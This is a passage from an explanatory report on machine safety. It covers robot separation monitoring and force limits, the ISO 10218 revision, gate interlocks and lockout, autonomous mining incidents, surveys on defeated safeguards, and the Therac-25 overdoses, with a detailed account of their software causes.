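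The third problem is latency, the delay between an event and the system's response. The reaction time in the formula should run from the moment a person enters the sensor's view. Svarny and colleagues counted their 0.1 seconds from the moment the robot received the stop signal, which leaves out the time the camera and the recognition software need. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, every further tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, 16 for the person's movement and 10 for the robot's.

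Faster robots are more sensitive to delay. The 4 milliseconds in the UR10e example equal two cycles of the robot's controller. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can add 33 milliseconds while the system waits for the next picture. At 5 metres per second, that delay adds 22 centimetres to the calculated 0.236 metres, almost doubling it.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* applies several deep-learning methods to locating people in a shared workspace. The aim is to let the robot move faster than would be safe in the worst possible collision whenever every part of every person's body is far enough away. A detection error then has more serious consequences because the robot is moving faster.

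Industry has been slower to rely on AI for this purpose. David Brandt, technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, which owns the robot maker Universal Robots, told Automation World that this is partly because safety is deterministic while AI is probabilistic. A light curtain responds to a blocked beam the same way every time. A neural network may recognise almost everyone, but its developers cannot list in advance the postures, clothes and lighting that will make it fail.

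The reliability required of these robots is hard to achieve. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022), slides by the leader of the working group that revised the robot standard, gives performance level d for speed and separation monitoring, which allows an average of at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If people approach a robot ten times an hour and a camera system detects 99.9% of them, it misses someone every hundred hours on average, which is 10,000 times the allowed rate.

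This comparison is rough. Many misses are harmless because the system detects the person in the next picture or the arm is elsewhere. Performance levels also mainly describe faults in the control system, and a working camera can still fail to detect someone behind a pillar. A buyer therefore needs to know both that the electronics meet level d and how well the sensor detects people in that particular cell's conditions. In its section on safety, *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* lists error rates among the characteristics that engineers must evaluate in a safety component, and adds that technologies that once fell short may qualify some years later.

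In 2019, Svarny and colleagues wrote that depth cameras were not yet safety-rated and that they expected certified products soon. Automation World reports that Sonair's ultrasonic sensor is now available in a certified version. It detects obstacles and people at any height, which is easier than identifying a person's head and hands.

A robot that slows for any approaching object is safer than one that slows only for people. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, other robots and driverless vehicles may also enter the robot's workspace, and the basic rule is that the robot slows for whatever enters. As the title suggests, a system that can tell people from machines could save time by slowing only for people. But if it mistakes a person for a vehicle, the robot keeps going, whereas the basic rule would have stopped it. The time saved would be greatest, and the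 temptation to make this change strongest, in a hall that people have left for the night, where mostly machines are moving.

Accident figures are somewhat reassuring. Nelson Shea reproduces German insurance data for 2011 to 2018, which record 72 to 170 robot accidents a year that kept someone off work for at least three days, and at most two deaths a year. The number of robots grew strongly over the period, but injuries did not. However, the data cover industrial robots in general, many of which stand behind fences, so they don't measure how well detection protects people in open cells.

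### Limiting the force of a collision

With power and force limiting, the robot may hit someone, but low speed, light construction, padding and motors that stop on contact keep the impact tolerable. The robot does not have to detect people beforehand. The designer must distinguish between transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. Hartmann and colleagues report that an annex to the 2025 standard gives pressure and force limits for both types of contact, covering 29 regions of the body, and that integrators now have to measure the forces and pressures in the finished application.

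Svarny and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a blow to the chest. The permitted speed is the highest tolerable pressure multiplied by the contact area, divided by the square root of the body's stiffness times the reduced mass, a value that combines the masses of the robot and the body part:

v_max = p × A ÷ √(μ × k)

A pressure of 2.4 million newtons per square metre, a contact area of 1 square centimetre, a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a reduced mass of about 9.2 kilograms give a speed limit of 0.50 metres per second. The robot ran at a more cautious 0.42 metres per second.

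Small changes to the task can use up that margin. Halving the contact area, for instance with a narrower tool, halves the permitted speed from 0.50 to 0.25 metres per second. Adding a 7-kilogram workpiece alone lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42. The specification permits no contact with the head at all, so even a force-limited robot needs another way to avoid people's heads.

Low speed makes the robot less productive, so designers often combine the two methods. Svarny and colleagues compared five arrangements in a simple task where the robot moved objects and a person regularly reached in to replace one. The distances below exclude their allowance for body size.

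| Arrangement | Robot slows at | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the robot's base, stop only | – | 1.97 m |
| Distance from the base, slow then stop | 2.13 m | 1.40 m |
| Distance from the moving parts, stop only | – | 1.17 m |
| Distance from the moving parts, slow then stop | 1.33 m | 0.60 m |
| As above, but stopping only for the head | 1.33 m | 0.60 m |

The last arrangement finished the task fastest, followed by the fourth. Measuring distance from the moving parts means the calculation doesn't have to include the arm's full reach, and a robot already moving slowly enough that a bump would be tolerable doesn't have to stop when a hand comes near.

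But the combination gives up the main advantage of force limiting. Until the camera detects someone, the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, twice the calculated limit for a blow to the chest. If the camera misses a person, both safeguards fail and the robot can hit them at full speed.

Operating modes can relax the limit too. An integrator may let the robot run faster in an automatic mode behind a closed gate, and protection then depends on the gate interlock. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition defines more precisely which safety functions must be active in each mode. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, reports in its account of the draft, *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, that workers may no longer watch the process by running a robot manually at high speed with some protective devices switched off.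 The published edition still allows high-speed manual operation, but only for checking a program, and the worker has to hold an enabling device.

A weak robot doesn't have this problem. The new standard puts a robot in Class I only if its arm weighs no more than about 10 kilograms, it can exert no more than about 50 newtons, and it can move no faster than about 250 millimetres per second. Nelson Shea specifies that the force and speed are those the robot can reach with every limiting function switched off. Nobody can relax these limits by choosing another mode, because they are physical properties of the machine. They also make the robot too slow for much factory work, and it can't become faster or stronger when everyone goes home.

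### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

Manufacturers have long sold force-limited robots as "collaborative robots", which can suggest that they are safe beside people in any use. The 2025 standard uses the word "collaborative" only for applications. It has no collaborative mode or collaborative speed either, as Nelson Shea explains.

ISO shows why the payload matters by contrasting a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The same arm could carry either at the same speed, so Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot on its own as an incomplete machine. If a manufacturer claims that its robot supports speed and separation monitoring or force limiting, Part 1 sets requirements for those functions. Part 2 sets requirements for the company that builds them into a cell.

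The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new version absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, so integrators no longer have to combine a general standard with a separate specification on working beside people. The instruction handbook also has to give more detail, including, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the number of persons and the stopping distances for speed and separation monitoring. A user can then check whether the cell still matches its design when a second worker starts using it.

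The standard covers industrial robots in places where the public has no access or where nobody expects them to be. ISO excludes several uses:

- underwater, military, law enforcement, airborne and space robots
- medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics and machines that lift or transport people
- service robots and consumer products to which the public has access
- multi-purpose lifting machinery such as cranes and forklift trucks

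Laboratory automation and warehouses remain within the scope of ISO 10218. For an arm on a mobile platform, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of the platform's movement. A company that sends such a robot through the hall at night therefore needs other rules for driving the platform, even if it has followed ISO 10218 for the arm.

The standard protects working adults and excludes the public. An employer can train workers, tell them where the zones are and expect them not to climb into the cell. A visitor or a child may not behave as the designer expected, so a robot that is acceptable in a factory can be unsuitable for a shop even if its sensors work equally well in both.

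## Gates, locks and closed sites that keep people out

A fence around a robot protects people without having to detect them. Outside a locked gate, a worker who runs or crouches is as safe as one who walks upright, and the robot can move as fast as its task allows. But sometimes somebody has to go through the gate to clear a jam or clean a sensor. The fence then no longer separates the worker from the robot, and something else has to keep the robot still until everyone is out.

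### One trip into a robot cell

Suppose a steel part slips out of the gripper and blocks the arm. In a cell with a locking gate, a worker who goes in to remove it would typically follow these steps:

1. The worker presses a request button at the gate, which stays locked for now.
2. The control system brings the robot to a standstill.
3. The lock releases the gate once the control system has confirmed the standstill, or once enough time has passed for the arm to stop.
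4. The worker pulls a personal key out of the gate lock and pockets it, or switches off the power and fits a padlock to the switch.
5. The worker goes in and removes the part.
6. The worker leaves, checks that nobody else is inside and closes the gate.
7. The worker puts the key back or takes off the padlock, then presses a reset button outside the fence, at a spot with a view of the whole cell.
8. A separate start command sets the robot moving again.

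The gate stays locked until step 3 because an arm takes time to stop. A person can walk 1.12 metres in the time the example robot from the previous section takes to stop from 2 metres per second. If the gate is closer to the arm than that, and a switch stops the robot only when the gate opens, a person can reach the arm before it stops.

Step 4 prevents a restart while somebody is inside the cell. The interlock detects only whether the gate is closed, so its condition is met if a colleague pushes the gate shut while the worker is bent over behind the machine tool. The reset in step 7 helps because it stops the robot from starting the moment the gate closes, but it depends on whoever presses the button having looked properly. While the key is in the worker's pocket, the arm will not move, whichever buttons the colleague presses.

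Microsoft's internal safety rules for robots require several of these steps. Putting a safeguard back in place must not restart the robot automatically, and staff must use lockout whenever they enter a cell for maintenance, cleaning or clearing a jam. Where a whole person can get inside, the gate must also be easy to unlock from within, with or without power, so that a worker shut in the cell doesn't have to wait for someone outside to notice.

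### Trapped keys and padlocks

In a trapped-key system, locks enforce the order of the steps by holding or releasing keys. The power switch holds key A while the power is on. Turning the power off releases the key, and removing the key locks the switch in the off position. The worker puts key A into the gate lock, which traps it, then opens the gate and takes out key B to carry inside. The gate lock keeps key A until key B is back and the gate is shut, so nobody can turn the power on before then.

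A purely mechanical system of this kind has no software to fail, but it still fails if somebody keeps a duplicate of key A, or if a second worker follows the first through the open gate without taking a key. When the first worker comes out and returns key B, nothing prevents a restart with the second worker still inside. A gate that several people use therefore needs a personal key for each of them and has to hold key A until all the personal keys are back.

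Lockout uses padlocks to keep a machine off while people work inside it. Each person fits a padlock to the power switch and keeps its only key, so the power stays off until the last person has come out. Cutting the power may not be enough, since compressed air can still close a gripper and a raised arm can sink. Workers also release or block any stored energy, then try the start button to confirm that the machine will not start. Under US federal rules, only the person who fitted a padlock may remove it, except under a set procedure for when that person is away. The rules exempt small routine jobs during production, such as minor tool changes, from lockout if other measures protect the worker effectively.

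Some work can only be done with the power on. A technician looking for an intermittent fault may have to watch the machine move, and nobody can teach a robot a new path while it is switched off. For tasks that require staff to suspend a safeguard, Microsoft calls for a dedicated operating mode that automatically selects suitable alternative safeguards. In the robot cell, this is the teaching mode, in which the enabling device and the speed limit replace the closed gate. Without such a mode, a worker who needs to see a machine running from close up may have to defeat the gate switch.

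### Closing a whole mine

Open-pit mines with driverless haul trucks are some of the largest areas that companies keep people out of. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*, reports that one Chinese manufacturer, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. A mine can't stop its whole fleet every time someone drives in to inspect a road, so it has to control who enters, and the trucks have to avoid the people inside.

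The international standard for these machines is ISO 17757. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024. It defines an autonomous operating zone as a "designated area in which machines are authorised to operate in autonomous mode", as quoted in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), an Australian state guideline. The definition does not specify whether people are in the zone. The regulator warns that people will be there, because somebody has to inspect the workplace, repair machines, maintain the roads and drive the service vehicles.

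Access rules therefore make up much of the protection. The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) has a chapter on access to the zone, permissions, warnings and changes of operating mode, and an advisory annex on access control systems. It also covers a system for stopping all the machines at once. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice that the Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote with mine operators and manufacturers. It lists measures for planners to consider: controlled entry and exit points, perimeter protection, signs and separate roads for staffed light vehicles. For repairs inside the zone, it recommends marking off a safe area both on the ground and in the control system.

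Rescue crews can't drive straight into an autonomous mining zone. The Department of Mines and Petroleum wants mines to have procedures for isolating all or part of the zone and shutting down the vehicles. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief the rescuers and may have to escort them. These steps protect the rescuers but can delay help for an injured person.

Keeping people out can prevent injuries. In 2019 two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia while travelling at 27 and 14 kilometres per hour. Nobody was hurt because no workers were there, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came on so suddenly. With drivers on board, the same collision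 could have injured two people, although a driver might have slowed down for the rain.

A near miss in the same state shows how a restart can endanger people sent to deal with a stoppage. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator, a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive them away manually. But the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system was keeping the trucks out of a "safety bubble", a protected area around those vehicles.

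Staff then deactivated the vehicles in the area. When they reached the last one that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab of one truck and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

This is like a colleague closing the gate of the robot cell while the worker is still inside, with a robot that restarts as soon as the gate shuts. Nobody had put the trucks into their suspended mode, and the operators didn't check the lights on the trucks that showed which mode they were in. DMIRS adds that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks also failed to detect the people about to board, so the horn was the only warning.

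Access control alone would not have prevented another collision, because the driver had a reason to be in the zone. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift on which the control room directed a driverless truck to turn right into a loop beside an excavator. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a display of the truck's path, but was not fully aware of the turn and tried to swerve too late. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres per hour it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

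People who know the rules also break them. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors in a light vehicle who saw an empty haul truck leave a controlled area on a mine site and assumed they could go in for a brief inspection. They skipped the entry procedure and collided with a loaded truck on their way out. The procedure worked only if they followed it, but a gate that stayed locked until the area was clear would have stopped them.

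Automated warehouses have the same problem on a smaller scale. In many, robots bring shelves or bins to people at the edge of a closed floor, which workers enter only to pick up a dropped item or recover a stalled robot. Locking out one vehicle does not stop the others. On 12 June 2021, an American employee was working on an automated guided vehicle when a second one drove up and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in a register of accidents. To protect someone in that position, the site has to close the surrounding area to all vehicles, as the mining code recommends for repairs.

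### Who gets hurt, and during which tasks

The best evidence on deaths comes from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, a robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

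Somebody was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%). The type of maintenance is known for 17 of these, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. So at least 29% of all the deaths happened during small interventions, when lockout can seem too much trouble. Layne gives no separate figure for programming, but cites earlier findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during programming, testing and setup as well as repair.

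These figures do not measure how much more dangerous maintenance is per hour, because nobody recorded how long people spent on it. However, people usually enter a fenced cell because of a fault, so a simple occupancy factor can understate the risk.

Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Fences may have increasingly protected everyone except maintenance staff, but better records are at least as likely an explanation. The register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the share of descriptions that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91% between the two periods.

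In 1979 an arm that retrieved parts killed a car worker, in the first known robot death in the United States. The arm carried on working, and nobody found the body for half an hour. In 1984 the arm of a die-casting robot struck and killed a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off or locking out the power. Another worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle, and another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. Layne notes that in the cases NIOSH investigated, the robot still had power, and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out.

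Injuries are more common than deaths, but the published figures include less detail about what workers were doing at the time. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA and identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that detects only a whole person entering a cell would not stop the robot when someone reaches in from outside.

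*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The total averages about 34 a year. The American reports average about 10, but they include only severe injuries, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Why people defeat safeguards

A gate interlock works only while it is connected and in place. The most detailed study of how often interlocks are disconnected or not in place is a 2006 report from HVBG, a German federation of accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. The report followed two surveys in metalworking companies.

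*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) includes a general survey in which 940 people estimated the share of protective devices that had been disabled in their companies or the companies they inspected. About 65% of them were inspectors or safety specialists. The average estimate was 37%, with 14% of devices permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. These figures are based on experts' impressions rather than counts of machines. Company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third, perhaps because they knew their own machines better or because the question reflected on their work.

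The detailed survey covered 202 actual cases of defeated safety devices. Inspectors filled in a questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on a visit or staff told them about one, so conspicuous cases are probably overrepresented. The most common methods were bridging or removing a switch, and leaving the metal tongue that signals a closed gate plugged into the switch while the gate stood open. Defeating the device took little effort in about three quarters of the cases.

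According to the report, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later and about half had a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old machines were not the main problem. An accompanying press statement on DGUV's website overstates these figures, saying that the great majority of the machines were recent and had the mark. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the device, and in ten the manufacturer supplied the means, such as a key or code.

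In the general survey, 43% of the answers about why people defeat safeguards concerned time: working faster, time pressure or higher output. In the detailed survey, about a quarter of the operators said the benefit was speed and productivity, and a similar share said that they could see the work better. In about 9% of cases, the job was impossible otherwise. The report found that 30 to 40% of the machines whose safeguards people had defeated for automatic operation or setup offered no safe way of doing the task. Carelessness therefore explains only part of the problem, although operators did underestimate the danger. They rated it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors rated it 4.2.

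When people had defeated a safety device for a particular task, they left it that way for automatic operation in more than two thirds of cases, although most could have undone it quickly. This is particularly relevant to unattended machines, because a two-minute adjustment in the afternoon can leave a gate without a working interlock all night. A technician who answers an alarm at 3 a.m. may open the gate expecting the robot to stop. About 5% of the operators in the survey did not know that somebody had defeated a device on their own machine.

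A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers 2020 to 2022. Its 839 participants were mostly safety professionals from many industries.

| | Survey published in 2006 | Survey of 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All industries |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
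| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The apparent improvement in the totals may not be real, because the two surveys measured different things in different industries. For wood and metal companies alone, where the problem was first measured, the new estimate is 39.6% of machines, which is little evidence of progress. Still, 57% of the participants believed that defeating had declined over the previous decade. DGUV recruited participants through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

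People still defeat safeguards in much the same circumstances. In the new survey, 63% of participants named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often do so, ahead of setup (52%) and repair (51%). A small British study for HSE on computer-controlled machine tools found that people defeated interlocks to set up, test programs and remove metal chips, and that both managers and operators considered this normal. Much the same tasks appear in the American death records.

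Movable guards, such as gates with interlocks, are the safeguards people defeat most often. In the German survey, 45% of participants said that people defeat them frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light curtains. DGUV explains that people find devices like light curtains less of a hindrance. A working gate protects people whom a scanner might miss, but people are more likely to disable a gate that slows down every small job.

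Management also appears to have a strong influence. Where superiors tolerated defeating, participants estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. Accidents caused by defeating had occurred in 37% of the tolerant companies and 18% of the others. Part of the difference in accidents may reflect reverse causation, because an accident is one way a manager finds out about a bridged switch. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item on the survey, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated devices. The figure is rough because the official accident statistics do not record defeating as a cause.

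### What designers have to do about it

The standard for interlocks on guards is ISO 14119, most recently revised in 2024. Designers following it start by going through the tasks that people will perform in each operating mode. They look for any that would be easier, faster or possible only with the interlock defeated, because these tasks give people a reason to defeat it. They should then change the machine, for example by adding a window, a better place to remove chips or a safe mode for setup.

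If people still have a motive to defeat the gate switch, designers have to make it harder to do. They can mount the switch out of reach or behind a cover, and attach its actuator, or tongue, to the gate with fixings that can't be undone with ordinary tools. They can also use coded pairs, so that a spare tongue won't fit or won't register. The highest coding level has more than a thousand possible codes. The control system can also check that the gate opens when it should. If a machine has received forty pallets through a gate that, according to the switch, never opened, somebody has probably bridged the switch.

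Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard refers to this edition of ISO 14119 and to ISO 14118, which deals with unexpected start-up. Under the robot standard, risk assessments should now also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Experts in two surveys estimated the rate at which safeguards are defeated at more than a quarter, so a designer can hardly call a bridged gate switch unforeseeable.

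The evidence better supports starting with why people defeat gate switches than starting with stronger switches. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) also argues that the key is to consider what users need during setup and troubleshooting. If nobody can repair a machine with the gate closed, a switch that is harder to defeat may lead people to find a cruder method. A safe troubleshooting mode costs more at the design stage, but it gives the technician a reason to leave the switch alone.

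### A faster machine behind the fence

Companies often fence off a robot so that, with people outside, they can run it faster, pack machines closer together and leave out protections that would only slow production. These changes make the space more dangerous for anyone who does go in. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second reaches a person two metres away in one second, compared with eight seconds at the teaching speed of 0.25 metres per second. At the higher speed, the arm also has 64 times the kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed.

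Closing an area to most people can reduce the overall risk and still leave one person worse off. In an invented example, twenty workers each reach into a slow robot's area 50 times a year to load parts, and one entry in a million ends in a serious injury. The company then automates the loading, closes the area and speeds up the robot. Now only a technician goes in, 50 times a year, but each entry is ten times as dangerous.

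| | Before closing | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| People who enter | 20 | 1 |
| Entries per year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of serious injury per entry | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected injuries per year | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Yearly risk for each person who enters | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Expected injuries halve, but the technician's risk is ten times what any of the loaders faced before. A company that looks only at the total would count this as a success. The NSW Resources Regulator describes the same shift in mining, where automation reduces the risk for some workers and exposes others to additional and different risks. Remote control took operators out of places where rock could bury them, but some then stood too close to the machines they were controlling and were crushed. Automatic roof supports in coal mines removed people from dangerous work but created a new risk that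 the advancing supports would crush someone. The regulator says that no reason for automating justifies an increase in the risk to workers, and that mines should assume an unintended encounter between a person and a moving autonomous machine could be fatal.

Designers can limit the extra danger by making the machine switch to slow, restricted movement whenever anyone enters. They can also reduce the number of entries. After the near miss with the two trucks, DMIRS told mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control. A remote driver could bring a truck to a parking area away from traffic, where a mechanic can approach it. If the truck can't move, the mine has to close the road before the mechanic goes to it.

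## Accidents after a safeguard was removed

Workers who bridge a gate switch usually know they have disabled a safeguard, but an engineer who leaves an interlock out of a new design may believe that something else already provides the same protection. Investigators have documented two such cases in unusual detail: a radiotherapy machine that overdosed six patients in the 1980s, and a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both ran without the safeguard for months or years before anyone was hurt.

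### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that treats tumours with high-energy electrons. It applied the electrons directly to shallow tumours. To treat deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which required about 100 times the beam current.

A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over a safe area. In X-ray mode, the beam hit the target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A third position held only a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The main hazard was a strong beam firing while the turntable was in the wrong position.

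*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the Therac-25's design to two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed with the French company CGR. Both were older CGR machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. They could work without the computer, and they kept their hardware protection. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread.

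AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. The computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position. Leveson and Turner see the decision as part of a wider trend in which companies considered hardware backups not worth the expense or trusted software more.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have revealed the danger, because it excluded programming errors, assuming that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and four in a billion that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing routines from both earlier models. AECL's quality assurance manager told customers that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours,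 but explained under questioning that he meant hours of use.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The first had been treating patients since 1983, apparently without incident, when the overdoses began. A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome for the patient |
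|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer that November; would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
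| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, in AECL's later test | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications |

Operators had little chance of noticing the overdoses. At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the "P" key to proceed. This happened four more times. In Tyler, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, because the beam was too concentrated for the chambers that measured the radiation and they gave a low reading.

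Operators routinely pressed "P" after a pause. On some days one clinic had 40 dose-rate malfunctions. An operator testified that instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

Operators also sat outside a shielded room to protect them from radiation, so they relied on a camera and an intercom to monitor the patient. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient felt something like an electric shock and began getting up to find help. Unaware of this, the operator pressed "P", and the beam hit the patient again.

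AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the Hamilton overdose, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switches and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor to check the turntable's position, and in November 1985 the Canadian radiation authority asked for an independent interlock. AECL did not install one then, and four more patients received overdoses.

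### An edit within eight seconds

The Tyler accidents involved a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. It happened as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, though the patient needed electrons, and moved the cursor down to the command line. The program then recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One task read the mode and prepared the beam for X-rays. It began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
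3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over.
4. The program was supposed to look for edits while it set the magnets. But it switched off this check after the first of several short delays, so it missed the change.
5. Another task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
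6. The first task finished, found data entry marked as complete and went on to the next phase. No part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.
7. The screen displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

The patient received a beam prepared for X-rays, but the target and filter were not in its path. Only fast typing triggered the error, and this operator had become fast through practice. The operator also often typed "x" by mistake because most treatments used X-rays.

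Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the cause by working with the operator, who remembered every keystroke from the second accident. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the keystrokes had to be typed quickly.

### A counter that returned to zero

The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause. During setup, the machine's program repeatedly ran a test routine that added one to a variable called Class3. The program checked the turntable only when Class3 was not zero.

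Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore returned it to zero. The test routine ran several hundred times during a normal setup, and on every 256th pass the program did not check the turntable.

The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, and gave the "set" command just when Class3 was zero. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in use, and the mirror scattered it. AECL corrected the error by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

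If the command came at a random time, it would coincide with a zero about once in 256 times, so a few dozen trials would probably not reveal the fault. A physical switch that kept the beam off whenever the mirror was in place would have worked regardless of the counter.

### Why the same error was harmless on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, checked whether the older Therac-20 had the same software problem. The centre used its machine to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trouble could then disappear for months.

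Borger realised that beginners made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain editing sequences blew the Therac-20's fuses because of the same software error as in Tyler. The machine's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so hospitals had experienced a potentially lethal error only as a nuisance.

Masking occurs when a second safeguard stops a fault so reliably that nobody recognises how dangerous the fault is. In an invented example, a program prepares a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and a separate circuit fails to block it once in 1,000 such cases. An overdose then occurs once in 10 million treatments, so the machine will probably seem safe for its entire life. Without the circuit, the same program causes an overdose once in 10,000 treatments.

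The earlier lack of injuries would therefore be almost no evidence of how safe the program is by itself. A record of how often the circuit tripped would be much more useful. In Chicago, the blown fuses could have provided that evidence, but nobody connected them with the software until after the deaths. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

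In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular system. Reusing a program that has hurt nobody does not make a new machine safe if that machine lacks protection the old one had. However, the evidence that the Therac-20's protection masked a software error concerns only the editing error. Borger's investigation did not show that the Therac-20 also had the counter error.

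AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the notice because it did not explain the defect or the danger it posed. After the 1987 accident, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine.

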